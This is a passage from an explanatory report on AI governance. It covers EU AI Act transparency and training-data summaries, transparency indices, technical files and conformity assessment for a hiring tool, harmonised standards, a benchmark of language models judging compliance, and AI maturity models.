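The EU's voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, turns these duties into specific measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes what signatories have to do. Because no single marking technique is reliable enough, providers generally need at least two:

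- **Metadata.** The file carries a digitally signed, time-stamped record that AI generated it. Plain text cannot carry metadata.
- **Watermark.** The provider hides a signal in the content itself. Text of fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) is exempt.

Providers can also keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems generate. They must let anyone check whether content came from their system, generally free of charge. The marks should survive ordinary editing, such as cropping or paraphrasing, and deliberate attempts to remove them. By 2 February 2027 providers must also make their watermark detection work with other providers' tools.

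For visible labels, deployers can use a free EU icon or their own design, which must include the capital letters "AI" and be noticeable without a click. In a video, the label appears at the start and at regular intervals. In a published text, it goes above or near the headline. Deployers must also document how they label content and check that the labels are correct. For the recruitment video, they could start by keeping a dated screenshot and the name of the person who checked the label.

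The code contains more than the law requires. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that "will" introduces a mandatory measure, "encouraged" a recommended one and "may" an optional one. A company that signs should record which recommended measures it has adopted, so that nobody later assumes it committed to the others.

The European Commission (2026) reports that it and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, have assessed the code as adequate. It lists 95 signatories for the provider section and 192 for the deployer section. The providers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as Ashby and Radancy, which make recruitment software. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code, while other companies have to show that their own measures are adequate. A vendor whose chatbot runs on another company's model will often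 need that company to add the watermark, but the vendor remains responsible for the watermark.

Outsiders can check some marks and labels without the company's help, which is unusual among the documents in this field. A journalist could run the recruitment video through the provider's detection tool and then look for the label. A positive result would be good evidence that the provider's system made the video, but a negative result would show much less, because someone may have removed the mark or used a different system.

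### Summaries of training data

The vendor's chatbot runs on a general-purpose model. Article 53 requires the model's provider to give certain documentation to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The summary is meant to help copyright holders, people whose personal data may be in the model and others exercise their rights.

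The Commission's template for the training-data summary, issued in July 2025, has three sections on the provider and the model, the sources of data, and how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary must be public by the time the model goes on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must post it on its website and everywhere it distributes the model. If the provider trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

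OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a company can fill in the template and still tell a copyright holder little. The summary names the web crawler (GPTBot), a public archive of web pages (Common Crawl) and three earlier models that generated synthetic data, and gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens. But where the template asks for the most relevant domain names crawled, OpenAI lists kinds of website, such as academic repositories and "region-specific portals". A newspaper could check whether it had blocked GPTBot, but not whether its articles were in the training data.

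Blankvoort and colleagues developed a way to grade such summaries. They broke the template into 242 questions, each about one quality of one piece of information, such as whether the provider's contact details are present. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), then multiplies the score by a weight for importance. The averages give one score for transparency, based on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and another for usefulness, based on accessibility and how easily the intended readers can understand the document.

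In January 2026, after an extensive search, they found four summaries and one similar document, from Microsoft:

| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

They found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The duty already applied to new models, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. When enforcement began in August, far more summaries appeared. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group that includes two of the study's authors, describes the summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers named Common Crawl but did not say which edition they had used, so nobody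 could look up the pages in it. No provider listed the websites it had crawled. Some used noncommittal wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, shows that the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 by early December. Only 11 received a B+ or better for usefulness, and most of those came from small or non-profit developers. None from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI got above a C+ for transparency or usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lab also listed 46 models whose summaries it believed were missing, up from 20 in August, though new releases and a wider search could explain much of that increase.

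The grades have limits. In the published study, one person scored each summary and a second checked the scores with the first, so the two did not work independently. They judged the documents without access to the training data, so a provider that invented a plausible list of websites could earn a better grade than one that was honest but vague. A good grade also takes less work for a developer that trains only on licensed data, as Bria says it did, because it has much less to disclose.

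A similar California law, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. Orr finds the early disclosures under it vague too. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March, and the company is appealing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Training data is only part of what a buyer or regulator might want to know about a model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford University, scores large developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report the third edition:

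| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Reports by seven companies; the researchers' own search for six |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how their models are used and with what effects. They published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This matters to a buyer because a model trained on the test questions can score well from memory.

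The fall from 58 to 40.7 overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many of the questions, made several of them stricter, and added companies that turned out to be secretive, such as xAI. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only two, so harder questions probably don't fully explain the larger drops.

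A company can also score highly without publishing everything the law requires. IBM and Writer took the top two places, yet the AI Accountability Lab's preliminary list of missing summaries includes several of IBM's newer Granite models and Palmyra X5, the Writer model that the Index assessed.

### What disclosure achieves

Critics such as Orr call much of this disclosure "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. They argue that disclosure rules reward companies for good writing rather than good conduct, and leave the people affected to find and interpret the documents. Orr adds that even a complete list of training data would not explain why a company chose that data, or give anyone a way to contest the choice. Defenders reply that the documents don't need many readers, because researchers, buyers and regulators can use them to catch false claims on everyone else's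 behalf.

The evidence supports the critics on readership. Trained students struggled to find New York's audits, so few applicants are likely to find them, though the study did not count how many tried. The Index also gives some support to the complaint about writing. Its average rose by 21 points in 2024, largely because the researchers asked companies for reports and the companies published facts they had previously kept private. This gave outsiders new information, but companies did not have to change how they built their models to gain those points.

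The defenders have a good case where documents contain specifics. Gerchick and colleagues could spot the made-up scores and repeated figures in New York's bias audits only because the reports were public. The AI Accountability Lab compared summaries with news reports and noticed, for example, that Anthropic's summary named no scraped websites, although Reddit had sued the company for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The lab could show that information was missing, but not that Anthropic had made a false claim. Vague documents protect companies in this way, and companies have reason to want that protection. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A precise list of sources could therefore be expensive for an AI developer, as a poor impact ratio could be for an employer.

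Legal force seems to matter more than persuasion in getting documents published at all. The lab's count rose from five in January to 39 in the week enforcement began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's demands covered copyright as well as security. Regulators are therefore asking about the same subject that the summaries cover, although they may have done so without the summaries.

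None of these studies shows that a company changed its data or its model because it had to describe them. The closest example comes from Blankvoort and colleagues, who offered to discuss their findings with four providers. By the time they wrote, only the team behind Apertus, which already had the best scores, had replied. It agreed with the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

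## Assembling the technical file for the EU AI Act

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must finish its technical file before the system goes on sale. Annex IV lists nine items that every file must contain.

The vendor plans to sell version 5.0 of its scoring tool from January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties begin. This version will run on Candidate B, the fairer model from its search. A new model is almost certainly a significant change to the design, so the vendor cannot rely on the exemption for systems already on the market. Its records already contain much of the material for the file.

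### The nine items

| Annex IV item | What the vendor writes for version 5.0 | Records that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, the software it connects to, how customers receive it, what recruiters see | Release log, sales brochure, instructions for use |
| 2. Components and development | Design choices and reasons, training data, human oversight, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | Dataset documentation, record of the search for a fairer model, test plan and report T-14 |
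| 3. Functioning and control | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, known limits, foreseeable harms, input data | Model card, bias test results, instructions for use |
| 4. Choice of metrics | Why these measures suit this tool | Test plan, but mostly new |
| 5. Risk management | How the vendor finds, rates and reduces risks | Risk register, including R-14; rating criteria; sign-offs |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the tool's life | Release log, incident log |
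| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied; the vendor's own solutions where it applied none | ISO statement of applicability, but mostly new |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A signed copy | None; the vendor writes it last |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The monitoring plan and how the vendor collects data | Monitoring plan, customers' monthly checks |

The statement of purpose in item 1 is short, but authorities will judge the rest of the file against it. If the vendor writes that the tool scores applicants for customer service jobs, tests on such applicants will support the claim. Those tests are not enough if the vendor also markets the tool for promotion decisions in its sales brochure.

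Item 2 is usually the longest and includes what the provider designed the system to optimise. To be accurate, the provider of this tool would write that the model learned to predict which applicants past employers hired. Test reports need a date and the signature of the person responsible. T-14 covers version 4.2, so the vendor must rerun the test on version 5.0 and include uploaded CVs.

Other companies may hold some of the material. If the vendor buys its CV reader from a supplier, Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but the version of Article 25 that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026 does not exempt suppliers of general-purpose AI models.

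Under item 3, the vendor can report 81% accuracy and an impact ratio of 0.92 for women. It has no figures for older or disabled applicants. The tool will score them too, so the vendor should either test the tool on these groups or record that it has not.

Explaining the metrics in item 4 needs the most new thought. If the vendor measures accuracy against past hiring decisions, an accuracy of 81% means only that the model usually agrees with past recruiters, including when they were wrong. An impact ratio based on the median score is also a poor measure for a customer that interviews only the top tenth of candidates.

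If the vendor chose to begin the history in item 6 with version 5.0, anyone who read the whole file would notice the gap, because the risk register in item 5 mentions the fault in version 4.3. Different people usually write the items in a technical file, so comparing them is a good first check.

Small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff and meet certain financial limits, can provide the nine items in a simplified way. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, the next size up. Firms that choose it must use a form that the European Commission has to produce and notified bodies have to accept. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized firms simplify parts of their quality management if they have no partner or linked companies. Previously only microenterprises could do so, and mid-caps still cannot. The vendor has 180 employees and could probably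 use the form, which may reduce the writing, but it would still have to run the tests.

### Internal control or a notified body

The provider's next step is the conformity assessment. For hiring tools, and every other use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider does this itself through a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI. The vendor has to:

- verify that its quality management system meets Article 17
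- examine the technical file to decide whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems
- verify that its development process and its monitoring plans match the file.

Comparing the file with the actual process could have caught the fault in version 4.3, because the file would still have described a model that ignored employment dates. Someone who read only the documents would have missed it. The Act doesn't require the vendor to assign this comparison to people who did not write the file, but doing so would be sensible.

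Annex VII sets out the alternative, in which a notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical file. The notified body can ask for further evidence, get access to training data and run its own tests if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It then issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for an Annex III system, and audits the provider periodically.

Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition that picks people out of a crowd, can require a notified body, as the recitals to the 2026 amendment confirm. The provider of such a system can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements, or common specifications, which the Commission can write. Otherwise it needs a notified body. Most of those standards do not exist yet, so for now few providers can make this choice.

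AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the product's own safety law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added. The amendment makes clear that adding AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Notified bodies that already assess these products can also assess the AI if authorities have checked that they are competent to do so, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

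If version 5.0 passes, the vendor signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the tool's compliance. Because the tool processes personal data, the declaration must state that the tool complies with EU data protection law. The vendor then adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The public entry will include the declaration and the instructions for use, so a job applicant could read both without asking the vendor. The vendor must keep the declaration, its quality management records and the technical file for ten years.

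A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the vendor supplies the new version only to existing customers. The vendor can avoid some of this work by describing planned changes in item 2, such as yearly retraining, along with the tests each retrained model must pass.

### What a harmonised standard does in law

Many of the Act's requirements are general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail.

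The Commission requests these standards from private European organisations, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Following a standard has no special legal effect until it is cited.

Once a standard has been cited, following it creates a presumption of conformity, so the provider no longer has to persuade an authority that its own method is adequate. Instead, the authority would have to show that the tool breaches the requirement even though the provider followed the standard. The European Commission notes in its request for the AI standards that the presumption extends only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A standard on logging would therefore not help the provider defend its training data.

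Providers can comply without using harmonised standards, but they must then describe their own solutions in detail under item 7. The European Parliament and member states can formally object to a cited standard, as the European Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

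### The first standard, EN 18286

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard contains requirements and guidance for AI system providers in any sector on setting up and maintaining a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

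The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written policies and procedures. These must cover design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring, incident reports, contact with authorities and staff responsibilities, among other things. The vendor's rule that no version ships without a bias test and the name of the person who would report a serious incident both belong in these documents.

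A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 might expect to have done this work. The European Commission considered whether that standard could satisfy Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, because the two differ fundamentally in their idea of risk and in their overall aims. The ISO standard helps an organisation manage its own objectives, so a lost customer counts as a risk alongside harm to an applicant. The Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights. BSI (2026), a British company that sells standards and certification, compared the ISO standard with Article 17 in a webinar:

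| Article 17 requirement | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers, according to BSI |
|---|---|
| A compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design and testing procedures for each AI system | Requirements for the organisation's processes; it can select the controls |
| Data management | Controls the organisation can select |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
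| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

BSI presents EN 18286 as an addition to the ISO standard, not a replacement. BSI has a commercial interest in customers using both, but the advice is reasonable for the vendor, which can reuse its role chart, internal audits and risk records. The vendor would need to add procedures for handling incidents and communicating with authorities. It could no longer leave out an element that Article 17 requires, even with a stated reason.

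EN 18286 concerns the provider's organisation, so following it creates no presumption that the scoring tool is accurate or fair. The standards that would support such a presumption are still missing. The European Parliament's research service reported on 21 October 2026 that all the other standards were under development. CEN and CENELEC had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

The missing standards include those on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Another, on logging, was still a draft in July 2026, according to iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a page in an online standards shop. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

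Most of the vendor's item 7 will therefore describe its own solutions. For the career-break test, it would explain why it copied real applications and why it set the average loss limit at one point. If a relevant standard is cited before January 2028, the vendor should compare its method with the standard and record any differences.

### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, before lawmakers had settled the final text. In the explanatory memorandum to its original proposal, the Commission estimated that making an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, meet the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The Commission also expected users of these systems, such as employers, to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

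*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether language models can assess compliance, collects other estimates. Haataja and Bryson estimated that an assessment costs €7,500 per system, while Laurer and colleagues estimated that it could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI project. The Commission's impact assessment put the time needed at up to two and a half days, which may be enough to check a complete file but is hardly enough to prepare one from scratch.

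None of these figures reflects actual spending under the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. Costs will depend heavily on what a company already does. The vendor has most of its records and mainly needs to rerun tests, justify its metrics and adapt its quality management. A competitor that never recorded where its training data came from might have to collect new data.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the 2026 amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they did little to reduce the burden and mainly bought the EU time. The simplified form may save smaller firms some work, but Raposo is right that the basic requirements for high-risk systems remain.

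### Can a language model judge the file?

If language models could assess technical files reliably, providers could check drafts cheaply and authorities could use the results to decide which files to read first. Marino and colleagues built a test of how well models do this. Real technical files are almost never public, so they used GPT-4.1 mini to write 120 extracts from files for invented high-risk systems. The systems had eight uses, including hiring, firing, credit scoring and exam monitoring. Each extract concerned one of five articles of the Act, on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, or accuracy and security. The researchers told the model to make a third of the extracts compliant and to build a specific violation into each of the rest.

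Six legal experts, who were law students, graduates or qualified lawyers, then scored the extracts. Three experts read each one and rated the probability that it complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how realistic the extracts were and gave a median score of 4 out of 5. Ten language models received the same extracts and similar instructions, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the experts' median. Results for five of the models were:

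| Model | Agreement with experts (weighted kappa) | Average size of the difference, in points | Average difference, in points (positive = more lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 extracts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

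The weaker models were often too lenient. o3 mini gave a higher score than the experts on 54.2% of the extracts and a lower one on only 1.7%. Overly high scores are the worse kind of error for a provider checking its own file, because the provider may stop looking for problems. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but reduced its agreement with the experts on the other measures.

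The experts also disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a level the researchers call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Experts gave one extract about risk management for a credit scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. Two experts, one consistently harsh and the other lenient, caused much of the disagreement, and without them the figure rises to 0.786. A provider could therefore get different answers from two qualified lawyers, at least until courts and standards settle what the articles require.

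The test was also easier than a real assessment. A language model wrote the violations into the extracts, and other models may find these more easily than an engineer's accidental oversight. An assessor of the scoring tool would have to compare nine items, look at the software and interview staff. The models in the test were given one extract about one article and could not ask questions. They could not have discovered that a CV reader was passing employment dates to the model if the file stated otherwise.

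Providers could also learn to write files that get high scores from a model. The vendor could reasonably use a model to find missing items or contradictions in a draft, but should not treat a high score as evidence of compliance. Marino and colleagues describe their benchmark as a starting point rather than a sign that models are ready for legal practice.

### Self-assessment and closed meetings

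An obvious objection to these arrangements is that most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves. The vendor, which wants to sell the tool, chooses its own tests and metrics, decides whether they are good enough and signs the declaration. No outsider has to read the file before the tool starts scoring applicants.

Lawmakers explained in the Act's recitals that they were limiting outside assessment at first because professional certifiers had little experience with this kind of AI. Member states' delays in setting up assessment arrangements partly support this reasoning, because requiring a notified body for every hiring tool would have worsened the shortage of such bodies. Authorities can also demand the technical file later and fine a provider whose system does not comply.

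An outside assessor would not guarantee a good assessment either. New York City requires an independent auditor, yet Gerchick and colleagues found an audit based on randomly generated scores. But a notified body has powers that those auditors lack, including access to training data and the ability to refuse a certificate. A fine imposed after a tool has scored thousands of people is a weak substitute for finding the fault beforehand. Until more notified bodies exist, a large customer could partly compensate by asking in its contract for an outside review of the technical file.

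The other objection concerns who writes the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that the standards bodies must go beyond engineering and make discretionary choices about how to protect fundamental rights. A standard for hiring tools might, for instance, determine whether providers must test for bias against disabled applicants.

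Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated this work. It wanted the standards bodies to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and wanted consultants to name their clients. It relied partly on a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The group had earlier put similar points to the European Commission, whose *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that transparency was a key principle of standard-setting and part of the standards bodies' code of conduct. But under the same code, participants must not reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes.

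The European Commission gave the Ombudsman a fuller defence. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work, and the Commission reviews every standard before citing it. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. A representative of small businesses leads the group that developed EN 18286, and consumer groups and trade unions take part with EU funding. ANEC, which represents consumers, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

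The Commission also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and the campaigners wanted consultants to disclose those clients. The Commission had no documents showing whom the experts worked for, so it could not check this from its own records.

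The Commission argued that it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as covering standards only after they are cited, which excludes drafts and minutes, and by then the choices that matter most to applicants have been made.

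On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and subjected their work to meaningful review. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Most of the AI standards are unfinished, so the committee could still publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations before it makes many of the remaining choices.

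## Scoring an organisation with a maturity model

A technical file covers one system, but a customer or a board may want to know how well an organisation manages AI in general. One way to find out is to rate the organisation against a maturity model, a scale of usually four or five levels that describes how developed its practices are. At the lowest level, staff typically deal with problems as they come up, while at the highest they follow tested procedures and keep improving them.

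### From software to AI

Managers have used maturity models for technology since the 1980s, according to *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024). The best-known early example is the Capability Maturity Model for software, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Its five levels were initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimizing, and several AI maturity models still use some of these names. The institute has also developed an AI maturity model with the consultancy Accenture, announced in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU’s Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*.

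In most maturity models, the designers divide the subject into dimensions, such as risk management or training, and describe what each level of maturity looks like. An assessor then answers questions about the organisation, ideally with evidence for each answer, and combines the answers into a score.

The result depends heavily on how the assessor combines the answers. In a staged model, such as CMMI, the successor to the software model, an organisation reaches a level only if it has the practices that level requires. Other models average the answers, so excellent training can make up for poor testing. The ML Test Score, a checklist for machine-learning systems, takes the lowest of four section scores so that no team can neglect a section (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, *AgentStripes*, 2026).

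### A questionnaire built on the NIST framework

Dotan and colleagues based their model on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which lists good practices but offers no way to rate how well an organisation follows them. Their main objections to earlier models were that companies had mostly invented their own terms and dimensions, which made scores hard to compare, and that many models assumed every organisation improves in the same order.

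Dotan and colleagues give Microsoft's model as an example. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues developed the model, published as *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (2023), from interviews and focus groups with over 90 specialists and practitioners. It places support from senior management at a late stage. That may suit a large corporation, but in a small firm the founder often starts the work. One startup told Dotan and colleagues it worried that a lack of written policies would overshadow the work it was actually doing.

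Their own questionnaire consists of statements about what an organisation does, such as "We document the human oversight processes the system needs". The appendix lists 59 statements under nine topics, although the main text gives the number as 60. Nearly all the statements carry references to the NIST items they come from. They apply from different points in a system's life:

| Stage from which the statements apply | Topics | Number of statements |
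|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Mapping impacts; documenting requirements; culture | 14 |
| Data collection and model building | Measuring risk; transparency; management plan; risk mitigation | 35 |
| Deployment | Pre-deployment checks; monitoring | 10 |

An assessor would therefore score a planned product on 14 statements, one in development on 49 and one in use on all 59. This prevents a team from losing points for not monitoring a product that nobody uses yet. An assessor with little time can score the nine topics instead of the individual statements, or score the organisation as a whole instead of each system.

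Each score runs from 1 to 5 and depends on three qualities, which the assessor rates as low, medium or high:

- **Coverage:** how much of the recommended work the organisation does. A company that evaluates security but not fairness would get a lower rating for measuring risk than one that evaluates both.
- **Robustness:** whether the work is regular, follows company-wide policies, adapts to change, and has trained staff, enough resources and the involvement of senior management.
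- **Input diversity:** how widely the organisation consults people inside and outside it.

A low rating is worth one point, a medium rating two and a high rating three. The total determines the score:

| Total points | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Low on all three |
| 4–5 | 2 | Medium, medium, low |
| 6–7 | 3 | High, high, low |
| 8 | 4 | High, high, medium |
| 9 | 5 | High on all three |

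Under this rule, an organisation that consults hardly anyone cannot score above 3, no matter how thorough its testing is. Dotan and colleagues gave consultation this much weight because AI systems can affect huge numbers of people, and developers need a wide range of views to understand those effects.

The assessor must also write down the evidence and reasons for each score. A missing record should not count as proof that the organisation did not do the work.

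Dotan and colleagues tried the method on public documents from two companies, scoring only the topic of measuring risk. OpenAI's 1,200-word account of its approach to safety, from April 2023, covered performance and privacy but not fairness or copyright. It gave few details and mentioned user feedback only briefly, so it rated low on all three qualities and scored 1. Duolingo's 18-page standards for its English test covered most of the NIST risks and described the intended work in some detail. But the document did not show that staff followed the standards in daily work, or that the company consulted test takers. It rated high on one quality, medium on another and low on the third, and scored 3.

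The choice of documents affected the result. In December 2023 OpenAI published a detailed 27-page framework that covered only catastrophic risks. Dotan and colleagues thought it suggested much more robust plans. A score based on published documents mostly reflects what a company chose to write. The appendix with these examples describes a four-point scale, but anyone who repeats the exercise should use the five-point rule.

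The assessor can average the scores by NIST function (govern, map, measure and manage) or by subject, such as fairness or privacy. A high average for govern with low averages for the other functions may mean that the organisation has written policies but largely ignores them. An organisation with a high average for privacy may not have looked at fairness at all.

In July 2024 the engineering association IEEE-USA published a 30-page version, *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance*, by Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. It keeps the questionnaire, the scoring guidelines and the adjustments for detail, life-cycle stage and number of systems.

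### Other models

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, published a model with a different main purpose, which is to help organisations adopt AI successfully (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023, *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide*). Ethical, equitable and responsible use is only one of the model's six pillars, so an organisation with good data and a clear strategy could get a respectable overall result while doing little about bias.

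*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) gives each organisation two scores from 0 to 100, to keep policies and safeguards separate. The organisational score covers areas such as governance, procurement and training, and each answer earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. The operational score covers safeguards in the AI systems, such as bias mitigation or tests against attacks. A safeguard earns 100 points if it is fully in operation and 0 otherwise. The average of the points determines the maturity level, from "initial" to "optimized".

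Scoring policies and safeguards separately is useful, but the two scores are not directly comparable. A company halfway through introducing all its policies and safeguards might score 50 for policies and 0 for safeguards.

Companies answered questions only about safeguards for risks they considered relevant. A company that selected only privacy and had every privacy safeguard in operation would get an operational score of 100, even if nobody had tested its hiring tool for bias. Reuel and colleagues found that companies which identified more risks had lower operational scores. They suggest that more risks make the work more complicated, but companies that overlooked risks were also asked about fewer safeguards.

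Two organisations with roots in software released AI maturity models in 2026. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture reviewed more than 100 existing efforts, analysed about three dozen models in depth, and surveyed nearly 600 practitioners. They found that existing models lacked measurable criteria and defined practices inconsistently. Their own model is mainly about adopting AI and getting a return on it, with risk and governance as one of eight dimensions.

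The other model is CMMI AIM, an extension of CMMI described in CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026). Trained appraisers assess an organisation in several domains. According to ISACA, the professional association that owns the institute, data, security and at least one of development and services are compulsory, and the other domains are optional. The optional domains include safety, which covers AI-related harm to people. A customer that receives an appraisal result should therefore ask which domains the appraisal covered.

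Naik and colleagues rate a single released version of an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as produce text. Their model is much closer to a product test than to an organisational assessment, but some of its rules would improve those assessments too.

| Model | What it rates | Parts | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotan and colleagues | AI risk management | 9 topics, 59 statements | Scores from 1 to 5 |
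| Vorvoreanu and colleagues (Microsoft) | Responsible AI practices | 24 dimensions | 5, from latent to leading |
| Bloedorn and colleagues (MITRE) | AI adoption | 6 pillars, 20 dimensions | 5, from initial to optimized |
| Reuel and colleagues | Responsible AI policies and safeguards | 2 separate scores | 5, from initial to optimized |
| Carnegie Mellon and Accenture | AI adoption | 8 dimensions | 5, from exploratory to future-ready |
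| CMMI AIM | AI practices and performance | 8 domains, 31 practice areas | Uses CMMI's appraisal method |
| Naik and colleagues | One release of an AI agent | 12 areas, 40 capabilities | 8, from 0 to 7 stripes |

### Working through an assessment

Suppose the employer in the example decides in November 2026 to assess itself with the questionnaire by Dotan and colleagues. It must first choose between assessing the whole company and assessing one tool. It chooses to assess only the tool that scores job applicants, because in a company-wide assessment a good result for its IT helpdesk chatbot would raise the average without showing how the company treats applicants.

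The tool is in use, so all 59 statements could apply, but the employer did not build it and cannot answer some of them, such as those about how the vendor tests security. If it marked these statements "not applicable", they would drop out of the average and the missing information would not lower its score. It should ask the vendor for evidence and record any statements it still cannot answer as unknown.

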